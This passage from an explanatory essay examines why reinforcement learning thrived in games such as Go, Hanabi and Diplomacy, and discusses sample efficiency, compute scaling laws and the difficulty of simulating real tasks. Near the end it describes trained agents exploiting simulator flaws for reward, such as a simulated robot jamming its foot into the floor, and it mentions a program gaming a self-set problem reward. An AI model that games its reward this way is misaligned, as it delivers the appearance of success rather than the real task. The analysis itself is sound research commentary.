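Their remedy, Other-Play, gives each player a different random relabelling of the colours in every training game. A convention that depends on a particular colour then stops working, and only strategies that survive relabelling earn a high reward. In symbols, the program looks for the joint policy *π* that maximises

𝔼*ᵩ* *J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))

where *J* is the expected score, *π*¹ and *π*² are the two players' policies, and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged.

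Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play trains a program to pull one of the nine, because its copy will always pull the same one. But two separately trained programs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-Play trains a program to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

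The researchers also tested an extra training task, in which the program predicts whether a card is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column hardly varies, so a developer who measured only self-play would have seen no difference between the worst method and the best.

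Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. Teams with the Other-Play program averaged 15.75 points and used up all their permitted mistakes in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play program averaged 9.15 points and did so in 85% of games. The improvement is clear, but the test was small and the players were casual. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so even a good cross-play score didn't guarantee that a program would play well with people.

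Three-player Hanabi is harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which Brown co-authored, reports that Other-Play programs scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 when all three players came from different training runs, and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. The paper's own method, which starts from play without any conventions, scored higher with Clone Bot.

Recent work suggests that careless training caused some of the trouble. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained in separate runs with ordinary RL methods coordinate much better with each other if developers strongly reward randomness during training and then have the finished agents always choose their preferred move. They also give examples of games in which this method cannot find the best strategy among those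 that survive relabelling.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked whether Other-Play still works when different programmers write the code. They imitated such differences by building 22 versions, training each eight times, and discarding 11 that played badly even with partners trained by the same version. In the cooperative game Yokai, the other 11 averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one method, and every partner had trained with Other-Play, unlike a human partner. Other-Play couldn't help in the driving game, because left and right are mirror images and neither stands out as the tenth lever does.

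### Diplomacy and human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power. They write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and they usually need allies to make progress. Only one player can win outright, so the game is zero-sum, but with seven players the minimax guarantee no longer holds.

In 2021, researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, including Brown, trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no human data. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. The team then extended the method to the seven-player game without conversation. A single program that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly against six programs that had learned from human games. Each kind of program played well only among its own kind, so DORA's poor result was not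 simply a sign of weakness.

This comes close to holding the method fixed and changing the game, which nobody did in the dispute over backgammon. The seven-player game is also much larger, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it is good evidence that the number of players matters, and that self-play's success in one version of a game may not carry over to another.

Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee. Brown's own program Pluribus learned six-player poker through self-play and beat professionals in 2019. Poker players cannot openly form alliances, so they have less to coordinate.

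Brown told Latent Space that he had approached Diplomacy like poker and that this didn't work. A player has to understand the other players and adapt to them, much as someone who joins a table of French speakers should switch to French.

Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Brown and his colleagues at Meta presented in November 2022, learned from human games and messages. It chose moves by predicting what people would do, and it negotiated in ordinary language. Its makers reported that it scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

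Human data can also choose the convention while self-play improves the program's skill within it. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, did this for Hanabi. They trained a program to imitate players in 101,096 two-player games from a website, and then continued with self-play, minimising

*L* = (1 − *λ*) *L*_RL + *λ* *D*_KL(*π*_human ‖ *π*)

The first term is the ordinary RL loss. The second measures how far the new policy *π* has moved from the imitation *π*_human, and *λ* sets its weight. The resulting programs played better than pure imitations and kept to human conventions. (A separate pair of programs learned the three-player game in the same way, from 46,525 games.) The researchers made the programs available as test partners but released only 3,079 of the human games, to see whether others could manage with less data. Their own methods,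 including one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, still had considerable difficulty.

Human data works well for learning conventions where a record of people doing the task exists, but that also makes the problem look less like a flaw in the algorithm. Self-play cannot discover which side of the road a country drives on, because that fact isn't in the rules, and a simulator with realistic human drivers would supply it. The flaw is in the algorithm only if a better one could learn the convention from a few minutes of watching traffic, as a tourist does.

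The problem of conventions also affects only some tasks, such as negotiation, driving and teamwork. A robot that picks groceries out of a bin has no partner whose habits it could misjudge, and a mathematical proof is valid whatever anyone else does. In mathematics, Brown worries instead that a program rewarded for setting its copy hard practice problems could simply ask for 30-digit multiplications.

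### How much information an episode provides

An episode that ends in success or failure answers one yes-or-no question. If the learner succeeds with probability *p*, the answer carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and it shrinks quickly as success becomes rare.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Average number of episodes to first success |
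|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 |

Competitive self-play keeps a learner near the top of this table because its matches are even. On a difficult task without an opponent, the learner may start near the bottom and stay there until its first successes.

The low figures make exploration hard. If a lock with a six-digit combination opens only when all six digits are right, a random guess succeeds one time in a million, and a failure doesn't show which digits were wrong. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, 60 tries would be enough. Many real tasks resemble the lock without clicks. For example, a program with five correct functions and one wrong one may fail its test just as an empty file would.

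Credit assignment spreads the same small amount of information over many decisions. A simple RL method makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely. If an attempt with 200 actions succeeded despite ten blunders, the method reinforces the blunders too. Blunders occur more often in failed attempts, so the method does make them less likely overall, but only over many attempts.

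A common form of RL for language models scores several attempts at the same question and compares each score with the average. If all the scores are the same, the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question one time in 1,000 has a 94% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Thomas Foster and colleagues, whose work the venture capital firm Amplify Partners describes on its blog, found that in two widely used sets of questions, models solved many on every attempt or on none. When the researchers favoured questions that the model solved only sometimes, training needed a third as many steps.

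The one-bit limit applies only to learning from the outcome, though. A method that can search in a simulator, as AlphaZero does, depends much less on the final result.

Pretraining also helps, because it raises the success rate before RL begins. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 1 in 10 increases the information per episode about fortyfold. Brown thinks this explains why RL for reasoning arrived when it did. He doubts that it would have achieved much with GPT-2, an early and weak language model.

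Francois Chaubard put a related objection to Brown in a 2026 conversation, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*. Chaubard argued that a model that had seen only bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, would never arrive at merge sort, a much faster method, however long it thought. Brown agreed that a model with such narrow training would probably get stuck. He said that more varied training gives a model some chance of stumbling on the better method, with less trial and error if its prior knowledge is better, and that the method's greater speed is then easy to verify.

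Brown's reply works well for mathematics and programming, where people have published a great many worked solutions, but hardly anyone has recorded how firmly their fingers press on a ripe tomato. That difference fits the uneven progress outside games, but it lies in the data, and the same learning algorithm can succeed in one domain and fail in the other.

Weak signals also don't explain the warehouse robot very well. If it succeeds at half its picks, the result of each pick provides a full bit of information, and an episode contains few decisions that could share the credit. The robot learns slowly because each pick takes about ten seconds. At that speed, one arm working without a break would need 14 years to make as many picks as AlphaZero played games of chess.

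### Sample efficiency and continual learning

If programs learned as quickly as people, a robot could practise in an ordinary warehouse for a few weeks, and nobody would need to simulate one. Brown says an expert poker player can judge an opponent's strengths and weaknesses within a dozen hands, but a program in the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. He says the number has since fallen but gives no newer figure.

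Progress on Atari games has been rapid since Rainbow DQN and its 83 hours of play. By 2021, the program EfficientZero had exceeded the human median after about two hours per game, on a smaller set of 26 games. It learned a model of each game and planned with it, as MuZero does. In 2023, another program, BBF, reached a similar level without planning. It used a larger network, learned from each stored experience many times, and periodically reset part of the network. More recently, GPT-6 Astra needed few actions on ARC-AGI-3, which is in some ways more impressive, even allowing for its earlier training.

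These results weaken the claim that RL is inherently wasteful and make the comparison with people harder to interpret. An adult who learns a new video game in minutes already knows about keys, doors and falling, and has had decades of practice at seeing and moving. If that experience counts as pretraining, Astra's advantage is less unfair than it looks.

BBF's resets point to a different weakness. Neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 with a long series of small tasks. A network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as two kinds of animal, then moved on to a new pair. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, no better than a simple linear model, although the tasks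 had not become harder.

The same group tested RL on a simulated four-legged walker and changed the floor's friction from time to time. The walker got worse at adapting as training went on, partly because many of its network's units stopped responding and the weights grew so large that further corrections had little effect. Self-play also requires a network to keep adjusting to new data, because the opponent changes whenever the learner does.

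Sutton's group also found a remedy, called continual backpropagation. It tracks how useful each unit is and regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful ones with new random units. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks. Like BBF's resets, this suggests that loss of plasticity is a real but repairable defect of standard methods, at least in networks of that size.

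The more practical complaint about today's language models is that they usually don't keep learning after release. Brown described them in 2025 as geniuses on "their first day on the job". A model that spends ten minutes on a task will spend another ten on a very similar one, because it keeps nothing from the first. He thought models would be much more useful if they could act like someone with six months' experience. Notes and long conversations help, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but they leave the network unchanged. Sutton considers this a fundamental shortcoming because his "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is always too large for a learner to master in advance.

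Extensive pretraining could conceivably make the problem worse by leaving a network less able to learn afterwards. When Brown and Chaubard discussed this with The Transcript Desk, the argument against it was that nobody had shown such a trade-off. The argument for it was that random changes to a network's parameters late in training often don't affect its performance, which suggests that much of the network has stopped contributing. Neither argument is conclusive, and developers of large models can avoid much of the difficulty by training a new model from scratch.

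Poor sample efficiency matters less where experience is quick to generate. AlphaZero could play all its training games within days, so its designers had little reason to care how many it needed. Brown similarly believes that RL with a large enough network and enough time could in principle do without human data, but that this is "not very practical", and he notes that an attempt to learn the video game StarCraft that way didn't work out well. If an algorithm fails only because it can't run for long enough, both the algorithm and a shortage of computing power are at fault.

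## The case for hardware limits

People who blame hardware expect faster chips to eventually make up for poor sample efficiency. Their best evidence is that simple, long-established algorithms have repeatedly exceeded expectations when run with far more compute.

### The argument from history

The best-known argument for relying on compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a few years to finish a project treats the available compute as fixed, so building in human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. Then much faster computers arrive and a simpler program overtakes it. Sutton gives the example of the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It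 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

This is advice about which methods to back, and it doesn't imply that every method improves with compute. The hardware explanation is a further claim about the past, that suitable methods already existed and only the machines were missing.

"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, found that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, it would have grown only about sevenfold. OpenAI named better algorithms and more data as the other two causes of progress, and conceded that massive compute sometimes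 just exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms.

A doubling every three and a half months is roughly an elevenfold increase each year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within two months that experiments growing at that rate would soon be unaffordable. Growth did slow, and GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. So money limited the size of experiments in the years when self-play seemed to be making no progress.

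### What the game programs used

The figures below are hard to compare directly because developers reported the computing effort behind the famous game programs in different ways. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.

| Program | Game | Practice | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | 4.9 million games in 3 days; 29 million in 40 days for the strongest version | About 300,000 times AlexNet's |
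| AlphaZero (2017) | Go | 21 million games in 34 hours | 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 to train the network |
| AlphaStar (first version, 2019) | StarCraft II | Up to 200 years of play for each agent, in 14 days | 16 chips for each agent |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years of play in 10 months | About 800 petaflop/s-days |

OpenAI Five is the best historical example for the hardware view. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions from each player. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally believed such long games would require fundamentally new methods, such as programs that plan at several levels of detail. Instead, the company ran a standard algorithm called PPO on a huge scale, and the resulting system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI concluded that people had underestimated existing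 algorithms, at least when these had enough compute and a reasonable way to explore. AlphaStar is weaker evidence for this view because it learned from human games before it began self-play.

Companies say much less about the RL they apply to language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of chip time on RL for its model R1-Zero, 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures are old by the standards of late 2026, and no comparable ones are public for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

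By a rough calculation, R1-Zero's RL training used computation on the same scale as the game programs. Each chip could do at best about a million billion calculations a second, so 100,000 chip-hours comes to at most about 4,000 petaflop/s-days. Chips seldom run near their top speed in this kind of training, and the real figure was probably within a few times OpenAI Five's. So RL on roughly the scale of a 2019 game program was enough to produce a strong mathematical reasoner in 2025. The main difference was the starting model, which DeepSeek had already trained for about 2.7 million chip-hours.

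Both sides can use this evidence. Those who blame the algorithms can point out that RL on that scale had already been possible for six years. Those who blame hardware can answer that pretraining itself turns compute into ability, and that the total cost was far more than anyone paid in 2019.

### More compute on the same problem

Comparing famous programs can't isolate the effect of compute because they differ in too many other ways, so a few researchers have kept the method fixed and varied the compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with AlphaZero's algorithm and Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones chose Hex because the board can be any size, trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had the versions play one another.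 Jones then used the results to give each version an Elo rating, like those given to chess players. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

Between random play and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. He found no jumps that would suggest a sudden insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), summarizing work by Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros, reports the same steady relationship for AlphaZero programs that play Connect Four and Pentago.

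Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Training a program to play perfectly on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on a single graphics card. If the trend continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, training on the same card would take nearly 100,000 years. That is a long extrapolation, and a program can beat every human without playing perfectly. But it shows how an algorithm that works on a small problem could look hopeless on a large one for lack of compute.

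Jones also measured how far additional training can reduce the number of positions AlphaZero needs to search before each move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until it was searching only a single position.

Jones had the benefit of a two-player game, where ratings rise smoothly. Scores in other tasks often don't. In the arcade game StarPilot, a program has to learn to aim and dodge before it scores 5 or 10 points, but then needs little extra skill to reach 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring a program's performance as the least compute that any network in their set needed to reach the same score. They called this intrinsic performance, *I*, and found that it followed

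*I*⁻ᵝ = (*N*₀/*N*)ᵃ + (*E*₀/*E*)ᵇ

where *N* is the size of the network, *E* is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants fitted to each task. Better performance makes the left side smaller. Each term on the right is a separate bottleneck, so a developer who enlarges the network but can't collect more experience reduces the first term and is stuck with the second.

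Hilton and colleagues calculated that even an infinitely large network would need about half as many interactions on StarPilot as the largest one they had trained. It would still need 18 million to reach a score that a person playing at a slowed-down speed reaches after a few games, or around 10,000 times as many as the person needs. For a one-against-one version of Dota 2, they estimated a gap of between 100 and 1,000 times. Even allowing for the knowledge people bring to a new game, a larger network is no substitute for experience in a program that learns from scratch, and extra chips help most where they can also generate that experience.

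They also tested whether delayed rewards prevent learning or only increase the experience it requires. In a toy task, a program labelled handwritten digits and received each reward immediately, but the researchers made the algorithm spread credit for it over as many as 256 earlier choices. The experience required grew roughly in proportion to the number of choices. This supports the hardware view, since more compute can meet a requirement that grows in proportion to the delay. However, the digits were unrelated to one another, so the program never had to explore or to complete one step before attempting the next.

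In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied A2C, a plain algorithm from 2016, to Craftax, a game in which a character fights enemies and descends through dungeons. They used small experiments to work out the best network size and settings for larger ones, then trained on 135 billion frames. The program scored 54.0%. The previous best published result was 20.6%, from a program trained on 4 billion frames.

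By the measure in the table above, each training run used about 0.12 petaflop/s-days, about 7,000 times less than OpenAI Five. The result therefore supports only half of the hardware view. A known method had much unused potential, but chips capable of that much computation existed in 2018. Hilton and colleagues observe that RL researchers usually judge a method by its sample efficiency, so researchers get no credit for using 34 times as much data. This may be part of the reason nobody had tried it. Craftax, which its designers built for speed, also appeared only in 2024.

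Zheng and colleagues warn against expecting one law to hold for all of RL. Over part of the range they tested, a smaller network overtook a larger one when both received more compute, so a designer who extrapolated from that range alone would have chosen the wrong network. In that range, the program was learning to enter the dungeon and gave up fighting, although fighting still earned rewards. Because it was replacing one skill with another, it didn't need a larger network's capacity, and the smaller network could process more frames with the same compute. Researchers use the term ray interference for cases like this, where learning from one source of reward keeps a program from learning from another.

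### How to read a ceiling

RL for language models has so far followed a curve that flattens out. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on RL with mathematics problems. They gave each model 1,000 problems that it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted the share of correct answers to an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

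*R*₀ is the starting score, *C* is the compute spent on RL, and *A* is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches but never reaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and *B* is 2. At *C*ₘ it scores 40%. Doubling the compute raises that to 52%, and doubling it again raises it to just under 58%. More compute can then add at most about two and a half points.

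The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. They then varied parts of the method one at a time to see which moved the performance ceiling and which only affected how fast a model approached it.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little change |
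| A better formula for turning rewards into corrections | Rose by a large margin | Faster |
| A larger model | Rose | Beat the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute |
| Longer answers allowed in training, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rose | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Rose | Slower at first |
| Less idle time between attempts and updates | Little change | Much faster |

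The first row is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a ceiling. Some chips generated the model's attempts while others updated the network, and because the two groups ran different software, they computed slightly different probabilities for each token. The learning formula depends on the ratio between those probabilities. A researcher who saw the curve flatten at 0.52 might have concluded that RL or the model had reached its limit, when rounding error was part of the cause. Running the same program ten times as long would not have fixed the error.

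More compute can also raise a ceiling if a developer uses it differently. Larger models and longer answers both use more compute, and both raised the ceiling. A flat curve therefore shows only that one way of using more compute has stopped improving results, with one model and one set of problems.

Which choices matter is less settled than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined all their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most of the ceilings were close together. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the smaller model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped a larger one. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so differences that small aren't meaningful.

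The paper presents its results as support for Sutton, because some methods that looked better with little compute turned out worse with a lot. Small batches, for instance, do better early in training but worse later. The same effect weakens any judgment of an algorithm, favorable or not, from the years when researchers had only enough compute for short runs.

Meta has since become one of the more confident defenders of scaling. In April 2026, it reported smooth, predictable gains from reinforcement learning for its model Muse Spark. The model's score rose by the same amount each time Meta multiplied the number of training steps by a given factor, a trend that has no ceiling. But Meta measured these gains on the problems the model had trained on.

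A straight line and an S-shaped curve can look the same for a long time, so a ceiling fitted before a training run starts to level off is little better than a guess. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to two training runs and then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The one also trained on programming began to level off, and the straight line predicted scores that were too high. Both curves were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

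### Toby Ord's arithmetic

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that more RL compute improves language models but thinks that the price is too high to continue. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, worked from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, *How Well Does RL Scale?* reads the chart for o1 as a rise from about 33% to 66% for 100 times as much RL compute. A chart that continues to o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000. From these, Ord takes the rule of thumb that going from 20% to 80% requires about 10,000 times as much RL. (Strictly, the first chart implies a factor of about 4,000 and the second about 7,000, which doesn't affect his argument.)

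A model can also improve by thinking for longer before it answers, and Ord finds that 100 times as much thinking achieves the same gain. He believes that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of long chains of reasoning. If so, much of the benefit depends on extra computation that users pay for on every question.

Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking is far worse than the one Jones found. In Hex, ten times as much training replaced 15 times as much thinking during play. In Ord's figures, it takes 100 times as much training to replace ten times as much thinking. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the learning method probably explains part of the gap, because ordinary RL for language models lacks the move-by-move targets that AlphaZero gets from its search. If so, a better algorithm could improve the exchange rate.

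Ord's point about cost depends on how small RL budgets were initially. R1-Zero's RL cost 3.75% as much as its pretraining, so spending ten times as much on RL would increase the total bill by only about a third. A second tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about three and a half, and a third would multiply it again by about eight. The first increases were cheap because RL was a small part of the total, and later increases won't have that advantage.

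Ord's reasoning is sound for a fixed method, but his evidence is thin. It consists of a few charts from one company, on one competition, where scores can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods can reach a given score with much less compute. Mathematics scores kept rising quickly in the year after Ord wrote, but that doesn't refute him, because he expected progress to come increasingly from longer thinking, and the companies don't publish what share of their gains comes from RL.

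### Does RL add abilities?

The usual way to ask what RL contributes is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a particular problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@1,024 gives credit for problems that the model almost never gets right.

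The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@1,024 of almost 100%. If RL turns it into a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@1,024 falls to 50%. The new model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve some problems that the old one sometimes could.

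Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Their RL-trained models did better than the originals when given a few attempts at a problem but worse when given a great many, which suggested that RL had made existing abilities more reliable but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. If so, extra RL compute can't take a model far beyond what pretraining gave it.

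The main reply was that such studies had stopped too early. In the ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 hours of chip time. They reported that the trained model found solution strategies the original had not shown, and that it did better even when both models were allowed many attempts at each task. The largest gains came on tasks where the original model had rarely succeeded. Liu and colleagues also took special measures to keep the training stable, so its length was not the only difference from the earlier studies.

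Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. They trained two openly available models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, adding 5,000 programming exercises to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024. Yue's and Liu's groups may therefore disagree because they used different tasks, models and training data.

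The researchers then compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as Yue's results suggest. Yet 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16. One programming problem was to find places in a text where two patterns occur close together. The original model compared every pair of occurrences in all 16 attempts, but after RL it used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of 16.

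This is weaker evidence than it seems that RL invented new strategies. A strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of RL, that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@*k*, so a rise in pass@1,024 doesn't show that RL created new ones.

The question probably has no sharp answer. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any text, including a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough one. AlphaZero's random starting network would also play a perfect game of chess once in an enormous number of attempts, yet nobody says that self-play merely made it more reliable. The important question is how rare a success can be for RL to still find it and make it common.

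Whether RL finds rare solutions depends directly on compute. A developer who can afford 10,000 attempts at a problem will probably find a solution that occurs once in 5,000, and RL can then make it more frequent. Better pretraining makes such solutions less rare from the start, and may cost less. In mathematics, developers can buy both more attempts and better pretraining, and the essayist Gwern's remark that in RL compute is data is nearly true, but it doesn't hold for a warehouse robot because faster chips would barely speed up its picks.

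## The case for the difficulty of simulation

Faster chips give a program more practice only if it can practise inside a computer. According to the simulation explanation, programs outside games had no simulation to practise in, even with good algorithms and large computers.

### The four parts of a simulator

To train a program for a job, a simulator must model how the program's actions affect things, realistically imitate any other people involved, score the result, and run fast enough to supply all the practice. In Go, the rules and a second copy of the program provide all of this. In other domains, practice can be impossible if even one of these parts is missing.

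A robot hand folding a towel is hard to simulate because of the physics. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a towel can crease anywhere. A common method treats cloth as a grid of points joined by springs. With a point every five millimetres, a 50 by 100 centimetre towel has about 20,000 points, and the software has to work out where each one goes and which layers touch, slide or stick. Stiffness and friction also differ from towel to towel and change when the cloth is damp. The rest of the task is easy to simulate, since nobody else is involved, a fold takes seconds, and a photograph shows whether it worked.

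Developers training a program to handle complaints for an online shop don't have to simulate physics, and they can let it issue any number of refunds in a copy of the shop's ordering software. The customer is harder to simulate. A language model can play that role, but it may describe the problem clearly and answer every question, while a real customer might confuse two orders or threaten to leave without meaning it. The program could learn to satisfy simulated customers and still handle real ones badly.

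Essays are hard to score. No program can reliably tell a good essay from one that merely looks good, and experienced editors disagree about which essays are good. The rest of the task is easy to simulate, because a word processor reproduces the act of writing perfectly and no one else needs to take part. A model can produce thousands of essays in an hour.

A drug trial has real patients and a score that researchers fix in advance, such as the share of patients alive after five years, but it is too slow to repeat as often as a game simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. If a program needed 800 five-year trials before choosing a drug, running them one after another would take 4,000 years, and running them all at once with 500 patients in each would require 400,000 volunteers. A computer model of the human body would be much faster, but nobody has one accurate enough to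 replace the trials.

Training in the real world avoids simulation errors, but nobody can speed the world up or rewind it, and mistakes can waste money or kill people. A simulator is faster and safer but less accurate. Better hardware reduces how much accuracy engineers have to give up. For instance, halving the distance between the points of a simulated towel quadruples their number, and a faster chip can handle the extra calculation. The simulation and hardware explanations therefore overlap when a simulator lacks accurate physics or speed. They differ when it has to represent what a customer wants or what makes an essay good, because no amount of calculation reveals either.

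### Small errors and long episodes

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and still be wrong about the outcome. Suppose that at each step it has a chance *ε* of making an error from which the simulated run never recovers. The probability that a run of *n* steps stays faithful to reality is

*P* = (1 − *ε*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*εn*)

| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
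|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A simulator with a 0.1% chance of error at each step will complete a ten-step task without error about 99% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about 37% of the time. To simulate a run as long as a Dota 2 match, with its 20,000 decisions, without error 99% of the time, a simulator could make no more than about one error in two million steps. OpenAI Five didn't face this problem because it trained in the game itself.

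The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but many physical errors shrink or grow. Suppose each step adds a small new error *δ* and multiplies the error already present by a factor *L*. After *n* steps the total is

*δ* (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹) = *δ* (*L*ⁿ − 1) / (*L* − 1)

Suppose a simulator adds a new error *δ* of a hundredth of a millimetre at each of *n* = 100 steps, and each step multiplies the existing error by *L*. If *L* is 0.9, the total stays below a tenth of a millimetre. If *L* is 1, the total is *nδ*, or one millimetre. If *L* is 1.1, it reaches about 1.4 metres.

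A marble in a bowl has an *L* below 1 because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, while a pencil balanced on its point has an *L* above 1. Control can also lower *L*. A robot that looks at an object after every movement and corrects its grip will tolerate a mediocre simulator better than one that carries out a fixed plan. The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate, and a long walk on flat ground may be easier to simulate than a single fold in a damp towel.

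Training also makes errors worse, because RL reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, even when the reward comes from a flaw. Some simulators allow solid objects to overlap slightly, then push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap. A simulated robot that jams its foot into the floor could get a boost that it wouldn't get from a real floor, and training would make it jam its foot more often. An engineer who checks the simulator by watching ordinary walking might miss the fault.

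The effect gets stronger as the search becomes more thorough. Suppose a program must choose among plans that are equally good in reality, and the simulator's estimates of their value have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the program picks the plan with the highest estimate, that plan will look better than it is by an average of 1.5 points with ten plans to choose from, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. The simulator is equally accurate in all three cases, but a longer search finds plans that are more overrated. Extra compute made AlphaZero stronger because the rules of Go contain no such errors, but in a flawed simulator some of the extra compute goes into exploiting the flaws.

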